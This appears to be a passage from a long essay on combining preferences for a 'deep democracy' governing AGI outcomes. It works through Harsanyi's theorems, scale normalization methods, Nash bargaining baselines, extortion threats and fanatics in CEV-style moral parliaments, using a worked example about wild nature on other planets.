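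She sees every outcome as a gamble over whose life she will have, so if she meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, she ranks outcomes by their average score. In the nature example, she has a 1 percent chance of being the animal advocate, a 49 percent chance of being a nature supporter and a 50 percent chance of being nearly indifferent. The average scores are 7.4 for S, 7 for M and 3.1 for Z. With a fixed population, averaging scores always gives the same ranking as adding them.

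However, the observer has to put everybody's preferences on one scale before she can average them. She must decide, for example, whether it is better to be a nature supporter who gets S or a nearly indifferent person who gets Z. People's own preferences don't settle this, because nobody in the example has preferences about being someone else. Harsanyi assumed that all observers would make these comparisons the same way. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, other researchers have often disputed this assumption. John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment but didn't let his deliberators use probabilities. He had them protect whoever would be worst off, which in the nature example leads to M.

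### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), has no imaginary observer. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- Society's ranking of gambles meets them too.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does society, and if somebody also finds it better, society ranks it higher. This is the unanimity condition, applied to gambles and made slightly stronger.

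In the notation of Mongin (1994), the conclusion is that society's score for any outcome must be

*u* = Σ *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*,

where *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s score, *a*ᵢ is a fixed weight for that person, and *b* is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

A case with two people shows where the sum comes from. Suppose Ana values getting one planet at *a*, Ben values getting another at *b*, and each values getting nothing at 0. Let *W*(*a*, *b*) be society's score if both get their planets, with *W*(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both their planets and tails gives them nothing. In the second, heads gives only Ana her planet and tails gives only Ben his.

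Ana has a one-in-two chance of her planet either way, and so does Ben of his. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so society must be indifferent too. Since society scores a gamble by its average,

½*W*(*a*, *b*) = ½*W*(*a*, 0) + ½*W*(0, *b*).

Society's score is therefore the sum of a part that depends only on Ana's score and a part that depends only on Ben's. When only Ana's outcome varies, society has to rank every gamble as she does, which is possible only if *W*(*a*, 0) is a fixed multiple of *a*. The same is true for Ben, so society's score is a weighted sum of their scores.

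This proof assumes that Ana can get her planet without Ben getting his, whereas in the nature example everyone gets the same outcome. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider the assumption harmless, because a moral theory should also cover cases that are merely possible. Other proofs don't need this assumption, but they don't always yield a unique set of weights.

People who care about equality can object that a society might reasonably prefer the first coin toss, even though neither Ana nor Ben minds which is used, because the first always treats them alike and the second is certain to leave one of them with nothing. A society that takes this view will sometimes reject a gamble that everyone wants. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise instead. If there is only one planet, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to Ana, but a society that weights Ana and Ben equally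 and scores gambles by their average has to rank the two options equally.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose the advocate and the nature supporters each have a weight of 1, and each nearly indifferent person has a weight of *w*. The supporters together prefer S to Z by 490 points, the advocate prefers Z by 10, and the nearly indifferent people together prefer Z by 50 × *w*. So S wins if *w* is below 9.6 and Z wins if it is above, and both results are consistent with Harsanyi's premises. Equal weights require more assumptions. Mongin (2010) adds one condition that treats people symmetrically and another that makes differences in score comparable between people, which Harsanyi's premises don't do.

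Amartya Sen objected that the scores might not measure well-being either, and John Weymark later formalised his criticism. A score based on gambles also reflects how someone feels about risk. Suppose a person's score is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total score of about 4.5, while one person with 10 units and another with none have a total of about 3.2. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, so a society that maximises total scores is giving priority to people who are badly off rather than maximising total well-being.

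One reply is that a gamble is better for someone exactly when it gives them more well-being on average, so that scores and well-being rise in proportion. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that this looks implausible at first, because it means that an even chance of doubling their well-being or losing all of it is as good for a person as keeping what they have. They defend it indirectly. If well-being is comparable and society treats people impartially, the theorem implies that everyone has the same attitude to risk, and neutrality then seems the least arbitrary one. This defence is rather weak, because people differ in how they feel about risk.

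A better reply is that there is no separate quantity for the scores to miss. Saying that one box is "twice the size" of another could refer to height, surface or volume. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, argues that "well-being" is similarly indeterminate, so Harsanyi went as far towards defending utilitarianism as anyone coherently could. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead assume that well-being is already measurable, and that society's way of adding it up extends to gambles in line with Harsanyi's conditions. From this they derive a weighted utilitarian sum. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that John Broome and Mathias Risse, who also defended Harsanyi, had found a feature of the theory that he and Sen overlooked, but denies that it settles the moral question.

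Whether the scores measure well-being matters less for deep democracy than for utilitarianism, because John wants to combine what people value, whether or not it makes their lives go better. But he still needs the weights. Harsanyi thought that anyone who accepts his premises must act as if they could compare people, just as a rational gambler must act as if they knew the odds. Even if he is right, it follows only that a specifier must choose some weights, not which ones to choose.

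### Stretching every scale from 0 to 1

The simplest way to choose weights is to give everyone's scale the same length. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, set each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1, then add up everyone's scores. They prove that this is the only rule that meets a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. Their main change is to weaken the independence condition so that strength of preference can affect the collective ranking. Karni and Weymark (2024) derive the same rule from Harsanyi's premises plus an impartiality condition, which covers cases where two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

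In the nature example, the nearly indifferent people's scores of 5, 5 and 6 become 0, 0 and 1.

| | People | S | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal advocate | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Nature supporters (each) | 49 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Nearly indifferent (each) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 49 | 45 | 51 |

Z wins, as it did under majority vote. Each nearly indifferent person now has ten times as much weight per point as a nature supporter, just above the 9.6 threshold. Equal say here means each person can move the difference between two options by at most 1, however much they care.

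The method also gives a lot of influence to people who see things in black and white. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, illustrate this with moral theories instead of people, though they think their arguments bear on both. Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and gives 1 percent to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If both scales have the same length, a lie is as bad on the second theory as those ten billion lives are on the first. So Sophie mustn't lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. Similarly, a citizen who considers every option either fine or unacceptable places the options in almost every dispute at opposite ends of her scale, while someone who makes finer distinctions usually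 places them close together.

### Equalising variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour variance voting. This method subtracts each person's average score from each of their scores, then divides the results by their standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from the average. A nature supporter's scores of 10, 9 and 0 have an average of 6.33 and a standard deviation of 4.50. A nearly indifferent person's scores have an average of 5.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47.

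| | People | S | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal advocate | 1 | −1.41 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Nature supporters (each) | 49 | 0.82 | 0.59 | −1.41 |
| Nearly indifferent (each) | 50 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 1.41 |
| Total (from unrounded scores) | 100 | 3.2 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

S beats Z by about 0.7 standard-deviation units. The nearly indifferent people's weight is now 9.54 times a supporter's, just below the threshold.

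The first argument for this method starts from a person who gives every option the same score and so has no influence on the decision. Everyone then gets an equal budget for moving away from that position. If we treat the three scores as coordinates in space, the straight-line distance from the nearest position of indifference is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal budgets give everyone's scores equal variance. The budget works much like the one in quadratic voting, because moving twice as far uses four times as much of it.

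But the result depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the largest single movement, the same argument leads to the 0-to-1 scale. If it is the sum of all movements, the argument leads to equalising people's average distance from their median score. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but concede that other choices are a matter of mathematical taste.

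Their second argument is about voting power, which they measure by how much a decision improves, by a person's own standards, when that person gets slightly more weight before anyone knows what the others want. If the improvement is measured on the same scale used to add up preferences, only equalising variance makes it the same for everyone. If voting power is measured only by how often the extra weight changes the decision, the argument favours a third method, which equalises the average gap between pairs of options. With three options, this method and the one based on the median give the same result as the 0-to-1 scale.

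The table compares these methods with two that philosophers proposed to show that the 0-to-1 scale is arbitrary. Andrew Sepielli's method equalises the distance from the average score to the best, and Sen's in effect equalises the distance from the worst score to the average.

| What is equal for everyone | Weight of a nearly indifferent person (supporter = 1) | S's lead over Z, in a supporter's points | Winner |
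|---|---|---|---|
| One point, as in the original table | 1 | 430 | S |
| Best minus average | 5.5 | 205 | S |
| Variance | 9.54 | 3 | S |
| Best minus worst | 10 | −20 | Z |
| Average minus worst | 19 | −470 | Z |

All five methods give the advocate the same weight as a nature supporter, because her scores are the same three numbers in a different order. M therefore never wins, and the methods differ only in how much they magnify the preferences of people who barely care which option wins.

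### Which options the scale covers

Small changes to the list of options can reverse S's win with equal variance. Removing M makes Z win by 51 to 49. Adding an exact copy of S also makes Z win, because the copy makes the nearly indifferent people's preference for Z more unusual among their scores and so gives it more weight.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method that rescales people's scores separately for each decision can produce cycles. When there are only two options, for example, rescaling gives everyone who has a preference the same gap between their two scores. Adding the scores then gives the same result as majority voting, so Ana, Ben and Cora's cycle returns.

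They therefore recommend setting each person's scale once, across all the decisions that might come up, so that people can treat some decisions as less important than others. Suppose 0 and 10 in the original table are each person's worst and best futures over every question a society might face. A nearly indifferent person's single point is then a tenth of her scale, because she cares about other things more. So the original scores are already on a common 0-to-1 scale, multiplied by 10, and S wins by 430 points.

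Setting the scale once removes much of the conflict between the methods, but someone has to decide which futures it covers. Suppose the nature supporters also dread a remote catastrophe so much that their scale is 100 points long, while everyone else's is still 10. Each supporter's preference for S over Z then shrinks to a tenth of her scale, and Z wins by 6 to 4.9. The result depends on how the supporters feel about a catastrophe that nobody is proposing. With variance, someone also has to decide how much each possible decision counts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight decisions by how likely they are before any evidence comes in. This requires a shared set of probabilities, but they point out that combining preferences requires one anyway. Broome showed that if people disagree about probabilities, society's preferences can't be both coherent and in line with everything people agree on.

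An AGI might supply the shared forecasts, but people who distrust them would also have to distrust their own weights. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that their approach is much harder to use in practice, because people rarely know how an option compares with everything else that could happen.

### People with extreme stakes

If a common unit did exist, some people might have far more at stake than others. Suppose the animal advocate cares *k* times as much as a nature supporter, so her scores are 0 for S, 9 × *k* for M and 10 × *k* for Z. As with the added animals, M wins by addition once *k* reaches 6, and Z wins once it reaches 392, against the strong wishes of 49 people. Philosophers call someone whose preferences are strong enough to outweigh everybody else's a utility monster.

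With larger stakes, one person can outweigh everyone else in the world. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a moral theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the theory agrees with utilitarianism about the value of a life, it determines the answer to nearly every question about lying, even for someone who is 99.9999 percent sure the theory is false. A single citizen who held it would likewise outweigh eight billion others on those questions. Someone who wouldn't accept any chance of a lie, for any benefit, has no finite score to add, because such preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's last condition.

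Both ways of rescaling stop this by reducing the advocate's scores to the size of everyone else's, whatever *k* is. But she also loses the advantage that deep democracy was supposed to give her, because a passionate person and an easygoing one with the same priorities now get the same say. She can get more influence over how wild animals are treated only by caring less about other things.

A limit on *k* would be a compromise. With a limit of 10, the advocate could get M but never Z. But a limit only helps people who can prove that they care more, and anyone can claim to care ten times as much.

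The choice of scale also matters for John's power-law argument, in which a few futures are worth vastly more than the rest. Suppose a person values one of a hundred possible futures at 1 and the others at 0. On a 0-to-1 scale, she can raise her favourite over the others by 1, as anyone else can. If everyone's values are scaled to a variance of 1, she can raise it by about 10, while someone who likes half the futures and dislikes the other half can create a gap of only 2. With ten thousand futures, her gap would be fifty times as large as that person's, rather than five. So equalising variance suits the people John has in mind much better, provided that nobody can inflate the number of futures.

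### How neutral can a method be?

Moorhouse and John agreed that no method is fully neutral, but John thought some come much closer than others and win broader consent. Two tests support the first part of his claim. First, doubling one person's scores should not change the result, because the unit is arbitrary. Unadjusted scores fail this test. Second, a method should treat opposite views alike. Suppose one person thinks nearly all futures are good and a few are terrible, while another thinks nearly all are bad and a few are wonderful. Sepielli's method gives the first person more influence and Sen's gives the second person more, so both fail. The 0-to-1 scale and equal variance pass both tests, which is a good reason to prefer them to the others.

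But these two methods pick different winners in the nature example, and the arguments for preferring one over the other are much weaker. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that equal variance is best, because it is the only method that both of their arguments support. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator on the same research, calls the search for a principled method a failure "in a certain sense".

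Whether people would agree to a method depends on when they are asked. If the hundred people already know the options when they vote on the method, 51 of them do better with the 0-to-1 scale, so the original majority wins at this earlier vote. They might instead choose a method for thousands of future decisions, with each person expecting to be in every row of the table about as often as everyone else. They could then expect an average score of 7.4 under a method that picks S each time, against 3.1 under one that picks Z, so nearly all of them would agree to count strength of preference across all decisions. This is Harsanyi's 1953 argument again, except that here people really don't know which row they will be in.

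The animal advocate has no such reason to agree if she knows she will always be in the minority. In the nature example, she gets her favourite outcome only when a method gives extra weight to the wishes of fifty people who barely care which outcome they get.

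## Bargaining from a baseline, and the problem of threats

The 0-to-1 scale and equal variance both first set how much each person's scores should count. Nash bargaining, the rule John prefers, skips this step. It multiplies everyone's gains over the baseline, so the units of people's scores don't affect the result. But the result depends heavily on the baseline, and people can try to shift it in their favour by making threats.

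### Four conditions and one rule

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can choose any of several agreements, or a lottery between them, and who get the baseline if they can't agree. Each has a scale of the kind von Neumann and Morgenstern described. Nash looked for a way of picking an agreement that meets four conditions:

- *Efficiency.* No other available agreement is better for both people.
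- *Symmetry.* If the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- *Free choice of scale.* Changing the zero or the unit of one person's scores doesn't change the agreement.
- *Independence of unchosen agreements.* If some other agreements become impossible and the baseline stays the same, so does the choice.

Only one rule meets all four. Among the agreements that leave both people at least as well off as the baseline, it picks the one with the largest value of

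(*u*₁(*x*) − *u*₁(*d*)) × (*u*₂(*x*) − *u*₂(*d*)),

where *x* is the agreement, *d* is the baseline, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two people's scores.

A small case shows why the conditions lead to multiplication. Suppose an animal advocate bargains with a nature supporter, and both score failing to agree as 0. Outcome S gives the advocate 0 and the supporter 10, Z does the reverse, and M gives them 9 each. M has the largest product, 81.

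1. Divide both people's scores by 9, so that M is worth 1 to each. The free choice of scale allows this.
2. No agreement now gives the two of them more than 2 points in total. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and a large chance of M would have a higher product than M.
3. Imagine that they could also reach every other pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less. Their positions would then be interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency would give each of them 1 point, as M does.
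4. Take the imaginary agreements away again. M is still available, so by the last condition they still choose it.

The rule extends to any number of people. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, uses a version that can give people different weights *a*ᵢ:

Π (*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(*d*))^*a*ᵢ.

Greaves's weights are the probabilities of different moral theories, while a democracy would presumably give everyone the same weight. She also mentions that in several plausible models of haggling, rational bargainers reach the Nash solution on their own, which is a justification that doesn't start from fairness.

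Nash's last condition is the easiest to dispute. Suppose Ana could gain up to 10 points and Ben up to 20, and each point Ana gains reduces Ben's gain by 2. Nash's rule gives Ana 5 and Ben 10, half of each person's maximum. If a new law then caps Ben's gain at 10, the agreement doesn't change, although Ben now gets his maximum and Ana still gets half of hers. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a solution that gives both people the same fraction of their maximum gain. Here that fraction is two thirds, or about 6.7 points each. This solution also measures gains from a baseline, so anyone using it would still have to choose one.

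### How the baseline gets past Arrow

When the nearly indifferent people rescaled their scores from 5, 5 and 6 to 0, 0 and 10, the option with the highest total changed. The option with the highest Nash product stays the same, because the rescaling also moves these people's baseline from 0 to −50. Their gains over the baseline become 50, 50 and 60, ten times what they were, so every option's product grows by the same factor.

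Picking the largest product is equivalent to picking the largest sum of logarithms,

Σ log(*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(*d*)).

With logarithms, equal proportional gains count equally, so raising one person from 1 point above the baseline to 2 counts as much as raising another from 5 to 10. The rule therefore gives priority to whoever has gained least. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes a family of rules that differ in how averse they are to inequality. Addition is not averse at all, the Nash product is moderately averse, and considering only the worst-off person is the most averse.

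John likes the rule because it responds to strength of preference without requiring anyone to compare people's feelings. He regrets that the logarithm keeps a person's strongest preferences from counting for much more than their weakest, and he thinks quadratic voting may do better in this respect.

The Nash product avoids Arrow's theorem by violating the independence condition. It ranks S against M by how far each is above the baseline for each person, so the baseline, a third outcome, affects every comparison. If people change their minds only about how bad the baseline is, the ranking of S and M can reverse. This is compatible with Nash's own condition about unchosen agreements because that condition holds the baseline fixed.

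The rule also favors tossing a coin for the only planet over giving it to one person, as Diamond does and Harsanyi does not. If Ana and Ben each value the planet at 1 and neither gets it without an agreement, the product of their expected gains is 1 × 0 = 0 if Ana gets the planet and ½ × ½ = ¼ if they toss a coin. Greaves is unsure whether this counts against the rule.

### What the hundred people would agree to

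In the nature example, suppose that without an agreement society loses the other planets, and that everyone scores this outcome at 0. S and Z then both have a product of 0, because the animal advocate gains nothing from S and the nature supporters gain nothing from Z. Only M is better than the baseline for everybody, so M wins, although it lost under both majority vote and addition.

But the margin is fragile. John explained his idea in a simplified form, in which everyone rates outcomes from 1 to 10 and the highest product wins. If the zeros in the table become ones and nothing else changes, the products are

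S: 1 × 10⁴⁹ × 5⁵⁰ and M: 9 × 9⁴⁹ × 5⁵⁰,

and S beats M by a factor of about 19. The advocate's rating of 0 worked as a veto. Her rating of 1 only makes M nine times better than S on her account, while the 49 supporters together make S about 175 times better than M. Any rating above roughly 0.05 for her worst outcome is enough for S to win.

The rule still protects minorities better than addition. On the 1-to-10 ratings, M would need only three advocates to win, compared with seven under addition.

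Nash also allowed lotteries, which change the answer even with the original scores. A lottery with an 80 percent chance of S and a 20 percent chance of M has a product about 13 times as large as M's, because the supporters get an average of 9.8 and the advocate gets 1.8. If people's scores are proportional to the number of planets, society could get the same result without a lottery by protecting animals on a fifth of the planets.

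The Nash solution is the first rule so far that guarantees something to people with unusual values. At this solution, a slight shift towards any other outcome can't raise the product of everyone's gains over the baseline. So if we divide each person's gain from the other outcome by their gain from the Nash solution, the average ratio is at most 1. With a hundred people and no negative gains, nobody's ratio can exceed 100, so everybody gets at least a hundredth of the largest gain they could have had. The guarantee requires a future that people can divide or decide by lottery, and a baseline that nobody prefers to any of the options.

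### Bargains that never happen

Other planets are empty today, so the status quo in the nature example is Z. From that baseline, the advocate and the fifty nearly indifferent people lose from any change, so Z stays. If nature supporters had already begun spreading wild ecosystems and S was the baseline, they would lose from any change, so S would stay. M would also stay if it were the baseline.

A commenter on John's post met the same difficulty while working on a moral parliament tool that used Nash bargaining to divide a budget between worldviews. The results were very sensitive to the default, and true bargains were often rare. Bargainers who were happy with the default had disproportionate power, because they had no reason to accept anything else. The team's first default gave each worldview its own slice of the budget to spend as it liked. Each worldview often had projects that suited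 it very well, so it preferred its own slice to any compromise. Setting the default to a neutral zero did produce compromises, but many bargainers would rather have had their slice.

Greaves's default is a lottery in which each option's chance equals the probability that it is the best. For a population, this is like picking a dictator at random. She shows that with only two options, bargaining never changes the lottery, because moving the odds towards one side's favourite hurts the other. Someone who is 90 percent sure that eating meat is fine, and 10 percent sure that it is seriously wrong, would therefore eat it with a probability of 90 percent, however serious the wrong. Her version does better when the sides bargain over several issues and each can give way on what it cares less about.

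She also found that the method gives almost no guidance if any party is completely indifferent, because that party's gain is always zero, and so is the product. Leaving out people who don't care at all solves this, but it doesn't help with people who care slightly, like the fifty in the nature example.

### Choosing a baseline

The table shows how the choice of baseline affects the hundred people. The last column assumes that scores are proportional to the number of planets.

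| Baseline | Best of S, M and Z | If society can divide the planets |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0 | M | S on 80%, M on 20% |
| Everyone at 0, with ratings from 1 to 10 | S | S on 92%, M on 8% |
| A catastrophe that everyone scores at −1,000 | S | S on all |
| Planets stay empty | Z | Z on all |
| Wild nature spreads anyway | S | S on all |
| Equal shares, or a random dictator | No agreement | S on 49%, Z on 51% |
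| Each person's own worst option | All products are 0 | S on 49%, Z on 51% |

**Equal shares** look like the most democratic starting point. Each person controls one planet, so 49 become wild and 51 stay empty. The supporters then average 4.9 points and the advocate 5.1. M would give all of them 9, but each nearly indifferent person would lose about half a point and can veto it. A random dictator gives everyone the same average scores and leads to the same deadlock. To get M, the others would have to offer the nearly indifferent people something they want on another issue.

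**The worst case** has the opposite effect. Few people can block a deal, because almost anything is better than the baseline. But when the baseline is very far below every option, the logarithm of each person's gain is nearly a straight line across the options, so multiplying gains is almost the same as adding scores. Each person's weight is then roughly 1 divided by their distance from the baseline, so people who dread the catastrophe most have the least influence over everything else.

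The commenter who worked on the moral parliament tool gave an example. People with one worldview care about everyone's suffering in proportion to its amount, while people with another care mainly about their own surroundings. The table shows each worldview's gains from two options.

| Baseline | Option A | Option B | Products, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 2 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 20 and 24 |
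| Worst possible outcome | 10,002 and 12 | 10,004 and 8 | About 120,000 and 80,000 |

Option B wins when gains are measured from the status quo, because it doubles the first worldview's gain. When gains are measured from the worst case, the same 2 points increase that gain by 0.02 percent, so the second worldview's preference determines the outcome.

Bargainers may fail to reach a deal even when the baseline is terrible. Suppose that everyone will suffer horribly without an agreement, and that two fanatics from rival religions each want all heretics to suffer. If every possible person is a heretic to at least one of them, then relieving anyone's suffering makes at least one fanatic worse off, and that fanatic will block it.

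When the commenter raised all this, John agreed that defaults were a problem and said he hadn't given them much thought. He expected that a workable system would have to sacrifice someone or give up some desirable property. He also acknowledged that without the requirement that everyone do at least as well as the baseline, some people would no longer have a reason to take part. That is a serious concession, because it weakens his defence of deep democracy as a bargain.

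A baseline gives people a reason to take part only if it describes what would happen without a deal. A commenter on a related post imagines a powerful party that expects to do better by killing the minority who strongly disagree with it and negotiating with everyone else. To persuade that party to join, an agreement has to offer it more than violence would. A realistic baseline therefore favours people with armies, but an equal baseline gives them a reason to reject the agreement. The realistic baseline is also hard to estimate, because nobody observes the conflicts that agreements prevent.

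Equal shares seem the better starting point for a deep democracy. They don't depend on who is strongest, and they guarantee everyone something even if bargaining fails, but somebody would have to be powerful enough to enforce them.

### Do people prefer multiplying to adding?

Moore and colleagues tested which rule people find more reasonable. They asked American adults to imagine a local health department choosing between three proposals, each of which would help three equally large groups by different amounts, and to pick the best compromise. Depending on the version, the benefit was a shorter wait for an appointment, a shorter journey, a cheaper visit or a longer life.

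In one scenario, one proposal would save the three groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, and another would save each group $51. The first has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201. The remaining proposal is worse by both measures.

The researchers ran four conditions with 102 participants each, showing them charts of the sum, charts of the product, both or neither. When the two rules disagreed, 67 to 76 percent of answers in the conditions with charts matched the Nash product, and 11 to 18 percent matched the sum. Participants preferred the product even when they saw only the charts designed to favour the sum. Without charts, 54 percent of answers matched the product and 17 percent matched the sum. Participants also preferred the option selected by the Nash product to the options selected by rules that subtract a penalty for inequality or depend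 only on the worst-off group.

The results without charts are less reliable. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42 percent of answers picked it, when guessing would have produced 33 percent. With charts, 64 to 76 percent did. Cases where the rules disagreed may have been easier because they often included an equal split, which people can spot without arithmetic.

The design also fixed the baseline in advance. Every proposal helped everyone, and participants saw only the improvements over the current situation. If the baseline were instead a situation in which every visit cost 100 dollars more, the same proposals would produce gains of 101, 201 and 201 dollars for the unequal one and 151 each for the equal one. The unequal proposal would then have the higher Nash product, about 4.1 million to 3.4 million. So the experiment is good evidence that people dislike leaving a group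 with almost no gain when the baseline is obvious, but it doesn't show what they would accept when the baseline is in dispute, as it would be for AGI.

The researchers also checked how often the choice of rule matters. The two rules disagreed in 17 percent of scenarios with random benefits between 1 and 101, 15 percent of those in Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of moral dilemmas, and less than 1 percent of those in the Moral Machine data on self-driving cars. Moorhouse's remark that the two rules almost never choose the same outcome is therefore wrong for short lists of options. It is more plausible when society can make fine adjustments to the outcome, such as the share of planets where it protects animals.

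### Making the baseline worse on purpose

If the baseline depends on what people would do without an agreement, they can gain by promising to do something terrible. Suppose Ana and Ben have 10 points to divide, and each would get 0 if they failed to agree. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. Ana then commits to a course of action that, without a deal, would cost her 2 points and Ben 6. With *d*₁ and *d*₂ as their baseline scores, Ana's share of the 10 points is

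(10 + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = (10 − 2 + 6)/2 = 7,

and Ben gets 3. Ana never has to carry out the threat. It pays whenever it would hurt Ben more than it would hurt her.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that caring about others makes people easier to extort. In their example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing, even if nobody carries out a threat.

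If some people carry out their threats, the harm could outweigh a great deal of good. Suffering may take far fewer resources to create than the happiness that would make up for it, and on many moral views bad things count for more than good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing such threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it requires sacrifices. They doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, and they say they haven't studied the issue in depth. Little public research exists, partly because writing about threats may encourage them.

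Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, modelled the negotiation itself as a game. In the version he published in 1953, both sides first commit to a threat and then bargain from the outcome those threats would produce. The baseline is no longer arbitrary, because it follows from what each side is able to do. But this rewards the ability to do harm, the kind of power that deep democracy is meant to make irrelevant.

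The same problem appears in larger groups. Diffractor's forum series *Unifying Bargaining* shows that the Nash solution and two other well-known ways of dividing gains are special cases of one general solution. That solution works out each person's share by considering ways of splitting everyone into two opposing coalitions. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that each coalition then tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's. A coalition can improve this difference by hurting its opponents, so people's shares depend on threats even if the whole group eventually cooperates.

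Diffractor tried to repair this solution by listing the attractive properties that only it has and looking for one to give up. A later proposal in the series, ROSE, is meant to resist threats, but it can give several answers to the same bargaining problem. The parties may then have to bargain again to choose between them.

Another idea limits the damage without making extortion less profitable. People could give their AI representatives a surrogate goal, something harmless that the representative cares about slightly more than its user's real goals. An extortionist would then do better to threaten the surrogate, so if negotiations broke down, carrying out the threat would harm nothing that mattered. Bob would still hand over the same resources, but the animals would be safe. The idea works only if the extortionist believes the representative really cares about the surrogate.

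A specifier could instead exclude threats from the baseline. One test is whether a person would do the harmful thing even if it couldn't influence anybody. Alice would have no reason to mistreat the animals if Bob didn't care, so her plan would be excluded. A nature supporter who would spread wild ecosystems anyway isn't making a threat, even though the advocate hates the result. Applying the test requires an AI to predict what people would do in situations that never occur. The test also fails to exclude harm by people who want to hurt others for its own sake.

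### People who want others to suffer

Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) is about how people who want to harm others for its own sake could affect a version of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In this version, delegates for billions of people negotiate in a moral parliament. They must bargain as if a randomly drawn vote would settle the outcome, though it won't.

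Cederborg imagines a tiny group of fanatics who believe everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates plan to vote for it, since even a few votes have some chance of winning the imagined lottery. The other delegates can stop them only by agreeing to a lesser punishment. They agree as long as a large chance of the lesser punishment is better for the people they represent than a small chance of the worst one. If an AI can invent a horrible enough worst punishment, the lesser one can be horrible too.

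In a note that he added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and gave it numbers. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. With nothing at 0, heaven at 1 and hell at −100, the random-dictator baseline is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to an ordinary person. That is slightly worse than nothing, so the 99 percent would rather give up the entire future than keep the baseline. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement the idea.

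In the comments on Cederborg's post, one reader objected that true fanatics are rare and that nobody would endorse eternal torture after careful reflection. If some people did, the reader argued, a designer could exclude them, and they are unpopular enough that few others would fight the exclusion. The reader also suspected that, unlike evolved minds, minds designed for happiness might be about as capable of joy as of suffering, which would make hell less extreme.

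These replies depend on each other. If fanatics are a fraction *p* of the population and hell is *H* times as bad as heaven is good, ordinary people prefer nothing to the baseline when *p* × *H* is greater than 1 − *p*. If one person in a million is a fanatic, hell would have to be about a million times as bad as heaven is good. The rarity of fanatics is therefore a good defence unless a superintelligent AI can keep making things worse without limit.

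Cederborg answered that removing the fanatics doesn't remove the flaw. Whatever population the AI starts from, the rule gives a bonus to those who most want to hurt others, and the bonus grows with the harm they want to do. He suggested that the AI consider a preference about a person, say Steve, only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of the AI considering it. The fanatics' delegates would then have no punishment to bargain with.

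This is better than asking an official to identify malice, because Steve can reject the preference himself. But someone still has to judge what counts as concern for his well-being, and sincere fanatics make that as hard to judge as it was for laundering. Requiring Steve's approval in every case would be safer, but the AI would then have to ignore kind wishes that he doesn't want. The rule also does nothing for wild animals, who can't approve or refuse. In the nature example, none of the scores is about another person, so the bargain would stay the same.

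Another fix is to consider only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than if superintelligent AI had never existed. This would rule out punishing heretics. But among eight billion people, there may be someone who thinks an AI that doesn't punish heretics is evil, and who would rather have no AI than let an evil one decide the future. Because the test gives everyone a veto, that person could block any outcome that spares the heretics, and the heretics could block any outcome that punishes them, so no outcome would pass.

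### When to bargain

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the result of a Nash bargain can depend on when it is made. Many people today could get most of what they want from a modest amount of wealth. Once they have it, each further unit of resources may be worth a small but steady amount to them, and they become much harder to satisfy.

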